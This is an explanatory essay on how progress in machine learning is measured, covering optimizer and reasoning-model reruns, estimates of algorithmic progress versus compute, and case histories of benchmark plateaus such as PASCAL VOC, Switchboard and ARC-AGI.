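The complaint is older than deep learning. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that simple methods capture most of the achievable accuracy, which leaves little for sophisticated ones to add. He took ten datasets at random and looked up the lowest published error rate for each. He then compared it with linear discriminant analysis, a very early method that separates classes with straight boundaries. His measure was

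share of the gain = (m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

Here m₀ is the error from always guessing the most common class, m_L is the error of the linear method and m_T is the error of the best method. The share ranged from 85% to 100%.

This measure makes the simple method look better than it is. On one dataset of image segments, guessing was wrong 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing, but it made about six times as many mistakes. Hand acknowledged this but replied that the difference affects only a few cases in a hundred. He expected such small advantages to disappear in practice, because the data a classifier is used on often differ from the data it was trained on.

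The statistician Jerome Friedman disagreed with the conclusion. In *Comment* (2006), he accepted that people often overhype new methods but argued that some are still important advances. The early gains may have been the easy ones. Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and questioned only their size in real problems. He also agreed that the ratio of error rates might be the right measure for reading handwritten postal codes, where the task hardly changes over time. The better measure depends on the use. A sixfold cut in errors is valuable to a postal service that sorts millions of letters, but much less so to a bank whose customers change every year.

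### Faster training with new optimizers

The same dispute continues over language models. Most developers train them with the optimizer AdamW, and many papers have reported alternatives that reach the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped. For the largest models, they estimated good settings from those found for the smaller models.

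"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" found that many earlier papers had compared their optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. In a small model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, which was enough to explain a claimed 2× speedup. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones, such as Muon and SOAP, shrank to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters.

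Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that last finding in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They suspect that the new optimizers seemed to lose their advantage in larger models because their settings were unsuitable there. When the researchers adjusted the learning rate and another setting to the network's width, Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly vanished.

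Small tuning errors matter because language models improve very slowly with compute. If loss falls with compute to the power 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate could hide a 1.4× speedup or make one appear where none exists. The two studies' results may also differ for other reasons. For example, the 1.1× figure is for models that Wen and colleagues trained on eight times the usual amount of text for their size. But both studies support a real gain for the best new optimizers, well below the 2× that many papers claimed.

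More recent work suggests that the answer also depends on the task. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares seven optimizers on models that generate data by gradually removing noise. After careful tuning, on two of the four tasks no alternative beat AdamW, and on a third the improvement was tiny. On the fourth, a language task, two alternatives beat AdamW by six to seven points of perplexity.

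### Reasoning models

Reruns can confirm gains as well as shrink them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested small open models trained to solve mathematics problems. Developers had made many of these by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In reinforcement learning of this kind, a model tries problems and learns from whether its answers are right.

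The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the rerun, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. Of the models that developers had tried to improve in this way, only DeepScaleR made robust gains across the tests, and it scored 37.0% on the AIME contest.

Other kinds of training did much better. OpenThinker2, which was trained on worked solutions written by larger models, scored 53.0% on the 2024 contest and 41.0% on the 2025 one, while the general-purpose model it was based on scored 12.3% and 7.3%. Those differences are too large for noise to plausibly explain. However, the worked solutions were new data as well as a new method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

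Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning made models overfit to the 2024 contest, because the models scored lower on the 2025 problems. The evidence for this is weaker. DeepScaleR's score dropped by 6.7 points, but the model it started from dropped by 6.4, and OpenThinker2 dropped by 12 without reinforcement learning. The 2025 problems may have been harder. The study also covers small models and public methods from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories, whose models made far larger gains on new contests that year.

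### One model, many scores

A score can also change when the model stays the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this by testing nine models under different conditions. The table gives the largest effects they reported.

| What changed | Largest effect on a score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which fixes the model's random choices | 15 points |
| Temperature, which sets how random those choices are | 15 points |
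| Top-p, which limits how unlikely a chosen word can be | 8 points |
| Computer hardware | 8 points |
| Testing software | 4.5 points |

Much of this instability comes from how small the tests are. The AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on a test this small. Averaging removes most of the luck in the model's answers, but it can't remove the effect of which 30 problems the contest included.

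The prompt also affects scores. Models trained to follow instructions did best when the question came with mathematical instructions and in the chat format used in their training, and worst when given only the question. Some base models, which haven't had that training, may do better without the chat format, so the choice of prompt could change which model scores higher.

Thinking time is harder to equalize. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a limit on output length can cut them off. Scores fell when the researchers lowered this limit. Published evaluations had used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a new model might beat an old one only because its developers let it write for longer. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, probably because models write more when a problem is difficult, so this pattern doesn't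 show that extra thinking does harm.

The number of attempts can change which method looks better. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose one model always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving each problem. Both score 30% with one attempt. With ten independent attempts, the first still scores 30% and the second scores 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

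Real models differ in this way, though less dramatically. On the 2024 AIME, DeepScaleR led the model it started from by 9.0 points with one attempt but by only 0.2 points with ten. Its training seems to have made it more reliable on problems that the original model could already solve sometimes. S1.1-7B, which was trained on worked solutions, led its starting model by 5.7 points with one attempt and by 13.5 with ten. A gain at one attempt therefore doesn't show that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, though it is still useful because users usually want the first answer to be right.

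For agents, the scaffold is another variable. The upgrade that raised Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 changed more than the scaffold, so the rise doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. To separate the effects of model and scaffold, evaluators need to run every model in every scaffold. These invented scores show why:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
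| New model | 50% | 70% |

A developer who announced a rise from 40% to 70% would be reporting the combined effect of the new model and the new scaffold. The new model scores 10 points higher than the old model in the old scaffold and 15 points higher in the new scaffold. There is no single correct figure for the model's share of the rise, because the new model gains more from the new scaffold than the old model does.

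### When the same settings are unfair

Training recipes interact with architectures in the same way. Wightman and colleagues developed one 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a similarly sized transformer (the design behind most language models). They trained each network with both recipes.

| Network | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
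| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network scores higher than the other when both are trained with its own recipe, so a researcher could make either one look better while keeping all the conditions equal. Comparing each network at its best is more informative, and it gives DeiT-S a lead of 0.5 points. That is far less than the 3.7 points between DeiT-S's original published score of 79.8% and PyTorch's 76.1% for ResNet-50.

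A serious objection to reruns that fix many settings is that the shared settings can handicap some methods. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 images for every loss function. When they tried batches of 256 on the bird photographs, one of the weakest methods, FastAP, caught up with the rest. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps the model's parameters small) of about 0.6, while AdamW needs about 0.1, so giving both the same value would handicap one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, therefore recommends comparable tuning budgets and warns against simply copying AdamW's settings.

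An equal budget gives simple methods an advantage, because 100 trials can cover two settings much more thoroughly than they can cover ten. Lucic and colleagues consider this fair because people who use the methods face the same problem. One track of AlgoPerf, a competition for training methods, goes further. According to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), each entry must use a single fixed set of settings for nine very different tasks. This tests ease of use well, but it could reject the best method for any one task. A laboratory about to spend millions on one training run would care more about the result after careful tuning.

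### Whether a better recipe counts as progress

Better training is a real advance, and some people object that reruns dismiss it as mere "tuning". The 80.4% ResNet-50 classifies more photographs correctly than the 2015 version, and working out how to train it took years of research. The recipe also helped other networks, raising ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 82.0%. These gains should count in full as evidence that the field improved. The rerun shows only that much of the credit belongs to training methods instead of newer architectures.

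It is less clear how useful the gain is outside ImageNet. Wightman and colleagues trained the old and new versions of ResNet-50 further on other image datasets. On five of them, the A1 version was ahead by between 0 and 0.7 points, compared with 4.3 on ImageNet. Scores on two of the five were already about 98%, which left little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the small gains on the other three. The new recipe seems to have been partly specific to ImageNet, or the further training made up for most of the difference.

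### Which fields researchers choose to rerun

Researchers are more likely to spend months on a rerun if they already doubt a field's results, so we can't use the published reruns to estimate what share of gains would hold up across machine learning. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched whole conferences instead of choosing individual papers, but they still chose the field, and they could test only the 39% of methods they managed to reproduce. Those methods may have been better than the rest, since their inventors were willing to share working code.

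Cost also limits what researchers can rerun. The GAN comparison took the equivalent of nearly seven years on one graphics processor, even though its images and networks were small. Only a few companies could afford to retrain several generations of leading language models with every combination of method and recipe. Smaller reruns are a reasonable substitute only if a method's advantage stays the same as models grow, and the two optimizer studies disagree about whether it does.

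## Estimates of how much progress came from compute, data and methods

Researchers cannot rerun the history of machine learning with compute, data or methods held fixed, so they estimate each one's contribution from past models. They collect the models' scores, dates, compute and training data, and fit a formula that predicts the score from the rest. The formula can then estimate scores for combinations that never existed, such as 2012 methods with 2022 compute. In these studies, compute and methods both contributed a great deal, but the estimates of how fast methods improved differ by more than a factor of ten.

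### The ImageNet estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted such a formula to 124 models tested on ImageNet:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(compute)

D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(training images)

Here σ is the logistic curve. Because the formula multiplies two fractions between 0 and 1, a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy low, even when the other is plentiful. At high accuracy, the formula behaves like a power law, with one part of the error shrinking as compute grows and another shrinking as data grows.

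The year terms represent better methods. Progress is compute-augmenting if better methods have the same effect as more compute, and data-augmenting if they have the same effect as more images. The fitted values of a₂ and a₃ were 0.159 and 0.154, so a model did as well as one from a year earlier with e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, times as much compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months.

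Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to resampled versions of their data and got an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 months (3.55 before rounding) to 25 months. A year of improvement in methods was equivalent to having 1.4 times as much compute at the slow end of that interval, about the pace of Moore's law (the doubling of hardware performance every two years), and ten times as much at the fast end. The data-augmenting effect was smaller and may have been zero.

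### How Shapley values divide a gain

A halving time doesn't show how much of a particular rise in accuracy came from methods. The answer can depend on which change one counts first, as these invented scores show:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 60% | 70% |
| New methods | 66% | 80% |

Accuracy rose by 20 points. If the methods change first, they add 6 points and compute adds 14. If compute changes first, each adds 10. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a cause's average contribution over every possible order. Here it is 8 points for methods and 12 for compute, or 40% and 60% of the gain. With three causes, there are six orders to average.

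In this example, 4 of the 20 points appear only when both changes happen together, and the Shapley value splits them equally. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one of the changes. New compute would have added 10 points with the old methods, although its Shapley share is 12.

Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted formula to fill in the missing combinations for 11 pairs of well-known models. The table gives three of the pairs, two of which start from AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

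| Models compared | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

They concluded that methods and compute had been about equally important overall, with methods mattering more in the early years.

"Methods" here covers everything that improved over time except the amount of compute and the number of images. It includes better training recipes, such as those that raised ResNet-50's score, and any gains from learning ImageNet's labelling habits. If a paper didn't report some of its training data, the formula would probably attribute the resulting accuracy to methods too. Most papers also didn't report total compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it.

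The 124 models are also few for a formula with this many unknowns, especially since compute and training data grew as methods improved. Very different values fitted the models almost equally well. When the researchers fitted the formula without prior assumptions, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of training data, so they added assumptions that favoured small effects. They also assumed that methods improved at a constant rate, and they say their data can't show whether this was true.

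A simpler approach is to choose a target score and track the least compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with AlexNet's accuracy as the target, and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months. But the result depends heavily on the target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, the halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than a month for 88%, because early methods would have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach 88%.

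### The same method for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, and compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, that interval corresponds to anything from a 300-fold to a 100-million-fold reduction in the compute needed.

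In a Shapley value analysis, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5–40%. This is compatible with rapid progress in methods, because physical compute grew even faster, doubling about every six months.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that these estimates can be biased because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate with more data, large datasets will look less useful than they are, and the estimated rate of progress in methods will be too high. If laboratories with better methods use more data, the estimate will be too low. In Whitfill's simulation, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in a case of the first kind and 16.5% in a case of the second.

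There is some evidence for the first kind. In controlled experiments, the exponent for the benefit of more data was about 0.37, but the language-model study estimated only about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by this exponent, so Whitfill roughly estimates that the study overstated progress by a factor of nine. If that factor applied to the whole result, the halving time would increase to about six years. He stresses that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

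In the 2025 Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues found a way around part of this problem. They placed models on a single capability scale that combines many benchmarks, and used the formula

capability = k × log(compute) + b

They estimated k, the benefit of compute, within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, which keeps the effect of better methods out of the estimate. The researchers then used b to measure the quality of each leading model's methods. Because b rose by about 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

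However, each family had only four models. Llama 2 alone implied a yearly factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range was 1 to 50. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and on the central estimate, methods would still account for slightly more than half of that rise.

### Methods that help more at larger scale

These formulas treat a better method as multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by removing improvements from a small modern transformer, first one at a time and then together. All the improvements combined, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

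They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

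The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers, all with an added feature that doubles their efficiency. The series appears to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with transformers that lack the feature, because it is always twice as efficient as they are. The 63% comes entirely from using the same methods with more compute.

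The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. This is plausible because careful tuning had already let an LSTM outperform two architectures proposed as its successors.

### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and separates the effects of compute, release period and developer. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, but the compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold. The paper attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

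The exact split is less certain than the general conclusion. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 2.5 units of log-odds. The formula attributes 2.9 units to compute, more than the entire rise, then subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted. When the researchers fitted only the 61 larger models from major developers, the estimated benefit of each tenfold increase in compute fell from 0.79 units to 0.47. At that rate, compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 units, and the estimated gain from shared methods rises from 7.5× to about 50×. These figures are also imprecise because the sample is smaller, and the compute figures for several large proprietary models are outside estimates. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models.

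Better data may explain much of what these studies call methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, well below the 44 expected if the two savings multiplied. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that some recipe improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

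One of the highest estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level. This method can count savings from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, without counting the compute used for the larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the earlier estimates and gives a guess of 10× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run a model.

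| Source | Basis | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet models | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | not given |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60× | not given |
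| Epoch AI | Judgement based on earlier studies | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates combined | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The estimates between 2× and 3× support each other less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that similar figures can measure quite different things, such as the cost of training a model and of running one. The narrow range for the small experiments is also misleading because it excludes uncertainty about larger models.

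### When compute or methods stop improving

The best score on a benchmark can keep rising without any progress in methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods triple effective compute each year on top of this growth, and a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.79 units of log-odds, as in the MMLU-Pro study, a record score of 80% would rise to 91% in a year. It would still reach 87% with no progress in methods, and many people would probably attribute the gain to a new idea. If compute stopped growing, the record would reach only 85%, even though methods were improving as fast as before.

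The slowdown could be sharper if new methods need more compute to show their benefits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, capability would stay flat until compute grew, even if researchers kept improving their methods. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have favoured such methods because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at a fixed scale.

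The frontier can advance without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored much higher on the combined capability scale. Part of the gain probably came from letting the model reason for longer before answering, which uses more compute per answer.

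Progress in methods can also be easier to see in small models than in record scores. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell about 50-fold among major developers. A curve of best scores doesn't show this drop, because a model that uses less compute to reach the same low score doesn't set a record.

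## Case histories of plateaus that ended and plateaus that lasted

Scores on one task can barely move for years without this showing in estimates of average progress. This happened in finding objects in photographs, transcribing telephone calls, solving the ARC-AGI puzzles and making predictions from tables. In each case a different kind of method eventually did much better. The records from those years show how much of the improvement an observer could have foreseen.

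### Object detection on PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC is a set of photographs in which a program must find every object from 20 classes, such as cats, buses and potted plants, and draw a box around each one. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. It is averaged over the classes and has a maximum of 100%.

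Around 2010 the leading programs described an image with hand-designed features, mostly counts of the edge directions in each small block of pixels. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing systems and from minor variants of successful methods. The paper introduced R-CNN, which used a neural network instead of hand-designed features. The table gives scores on the 2010 version of the test.

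| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model (edge features) | 33.4% |
| UVA system (several hand-designed features) | 35.1% |
| Regionlets | 39.7% |
| SegDPM, the previous leader | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with corrected boxes | 53.7% |

The plateau was far below the ceiling. The deformable part model scored 53.4% on buses but only 10.8% on potted plants, and wrong labels could hardly explain a score that low. Researchers had also tried to improve the features without changing the rest of the system. Two attempts to learn features from data gained 2.5 and 4 points over their own baselines.

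In R-CNN, an existing program proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, a neural network turns each region into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a simple classifier for each class scores that list. The UVA system used the same region proposals, so the 15-point gap between it and the basic R-CNN comes from the later steps. Girshick and colleagues made their design choices on the 2007 version and submitted each of their two variants to the later test only once, so there was little opportunity for adaptive overfitting.

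R-CNN's lead over the deformable part model doesn't isolate the effect of the network, because R-CNN also had more data. Its network had first learned to classify 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. On the 2007 PASCAL VOC test, R-CNN scored 46.2% with a network trained only on those photographs, while the deformable part model scored 33.7%. Further training on VOC raised R-CNN's score to 54.2%, and a deeper network with corrected boxes later reached 66.0%. VOC alone had too few labelled images to train a network of this size, so the method that ended the plateau depended on a dataset built for another task.

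In late 2012, the one good clue that the plateau in detection on VOC might end was that a neural network had just won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Researchers at the contest's workshop argued over whether that result would carry over to detection. Another group trained a network to predict the boxes directly and got 30.5% on the 2007 test, which was worse than the old method. Anyone who judged neural networks by that result would have expected the plateau to continue.

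Scores on VOC later flattened again, for different reasons. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) reports that scores on the 2007 test were levelling off at around 80 and that some researchers suspected overfitting to the small test set. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) attributes the saturation to the small number of classes and the typical, uncluttered views of objects, and notes that the lenient scoring rule accepted boxes that were only roughly placed. Researchers moved to larger datasets with stricter rules, so the second plateau had little to do with the limits of neural networks.

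### Telephone speech on Switchboard

Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, recorded around 1990. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. IBM's error rate fell from over 40% in the mid-1990s to about 15% in 2004. The 2004 system combined several recognizers and was trained on about 2,100 hours of calls. Like its rivals, it used Gaussian mixture models, which describe each speech sound with a set of bell-shaped curves.

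Richard Lippmann had estimated in 1997 that people got about 4% of the words wrong, so there was still plenty of room to improve. But the stall that followed was partly due to neglect, because the US defense agency DARPA ended the programme that had funded much of this work and the government's evaluations moved to recordings of meetings. With fewer teams competing, the flat record was weaker evidence that the old method had reached its limit.

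In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network. With both kinds of system trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5% (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*). That was a large improvement but probably not a record, since the elaborate systems of 2004 had already reached about 15% on a different set of calls. The controlled comparison therefore showed the advance before a chart of the best scores would have.

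The old method was also still improving with more data. A 2012 review by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues lists a Gaussian system that reached a word error rate of 18.6% on the same test with about 2,000 hours of training speech. It needed more than six times as much data to match the network.

Neural networks then cut the error rate quickly, to 8.0% at IBM in 2015. In 2016 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity. The team had sent the test recordings through the company's usual transcription service, where one person typed each call and a second corrected it. The transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong.

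IBM disputed the human figure in 2017. It hired three transcribers, who knew about the experiment, and had a fourth person check their work. The best of the three got 5.1% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so by this standard neither company had reached parity. A few months later, Microsoft reported 5.1% on Switchboard, which matched IBM's best transcriber on that half of the test. On CallHome, Microsoft's 2016 system had made about 60% more errors than that transcriber.

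The Switchboard half was also unusually easy for machines. IBM's researchers pointed out that 36 of its 40 speakers appeared in the training data. This overlap might explain part of the difference between the two halves, although conversations between relatives are probably harder to follow anyway.

The dispute over human accuracy affects how to interpret the later scores, but not the earlier plateau. An error rate of 15% is far above every estimate of human error, so an observer in 2005 could be confident that there was still room to improve on the test. At 5.1%, an uncertainty of a point or two in human accuracy makes it unclear whether the remaining errors are due to the machine, so scores that flatten at that level are hard to interpret.

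### ARC-AGI

François Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers don't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests.

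The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Progress was slow for years afterwards. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts scores below 20% until 2024, though the foundation's report on the 2024 contest gives 33% as the earlier record. Language models contributed little. They became much larger between 2019 and 2024 and improved on nearly every other benchmark, but still did badly on this one.

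Two methods ended the plateau in late 2024. One was test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters to each new puzzle before answering. This method reached 53.5% in that year's contest. The other was training a model to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI did with o3. On 20 December, ARC Prize announced that o3 had scored 75.7% under the usual spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from preparation for the test.

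The plateau had been good evidence about the method being tested. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest base models, which answer without any such adaptation, still performed poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. Someone who concluded in 2023 that larger base models would not solve ARC-AGI was right, but it would have been easy to extend that conclusion to all language models. That would have been wrong, because o3 was a language model with a different kind of training.

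Size wasn't the missing ingredient either. One later system, the Tiny Recursive Model, reached 45% on the same puzzles with only 7 million parameters.

#### The harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes each. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85%, the organizers' main goal, and that the winner scored 91.25%. All the winning programs ran offline.

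No single idea seems to account for the rise. Frieder's system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an openly available language model and several agents that wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle. Frieder credits many design and training choices for the result.

Familiarity with the format may also have helped the leading commercial models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet used ARC's colours for those numbers in its reasoning. The foundation believes that developers' training data now includes many similar puzzles. That would make a high score weaker evidence that a model can adapt to something new, though the model would still have to solve private puzzles it had never seen.

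#### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by people, meaning at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person might not finish them all.

A model gets credit for completing a level in few moves:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

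A cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline. A model that completes every level scores 11% if it needs three times as many moves as the baseline, and 44% if it needs one and a half times as many. A steady improvement in efficiency can therefore look like a sudden jump. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the easy opening levels scores very little.

At launch, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In the spring, The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that two newer models were still below 1% and that the foundation had traced their failures to three recurring reasoning errors. The table shows the later results. The standard setup lets a model carry its own notes from one move to the next. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories so that they fit.

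| Reported | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The low scores of the first few months were partly due to the test setup. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense its history. With these settings, it completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

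But the setup can't explain the whole rise. The newer model was also clearly better at learning the games. From July to September the best score in the standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, even though the model still couldn't see its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The launch paper contained a hint of this. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% inside control code that researchers had built by hand, so it could play that game well with the right support. In another game it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that specially built control code doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, but predicted that the best general ideas from such code would become part of the models themselves. Both claims were reasonable, but neither gave any reason to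 expect near-perfect scores within six months.

### Predictions from tables

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact. For years the best way to predict a missing column was an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree sorts rows with a series of questions, such as whether a customer is over 40. In the most successful versions, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks had overtaken older methods on images, speech and text by the mid-2010s, but not on tables.

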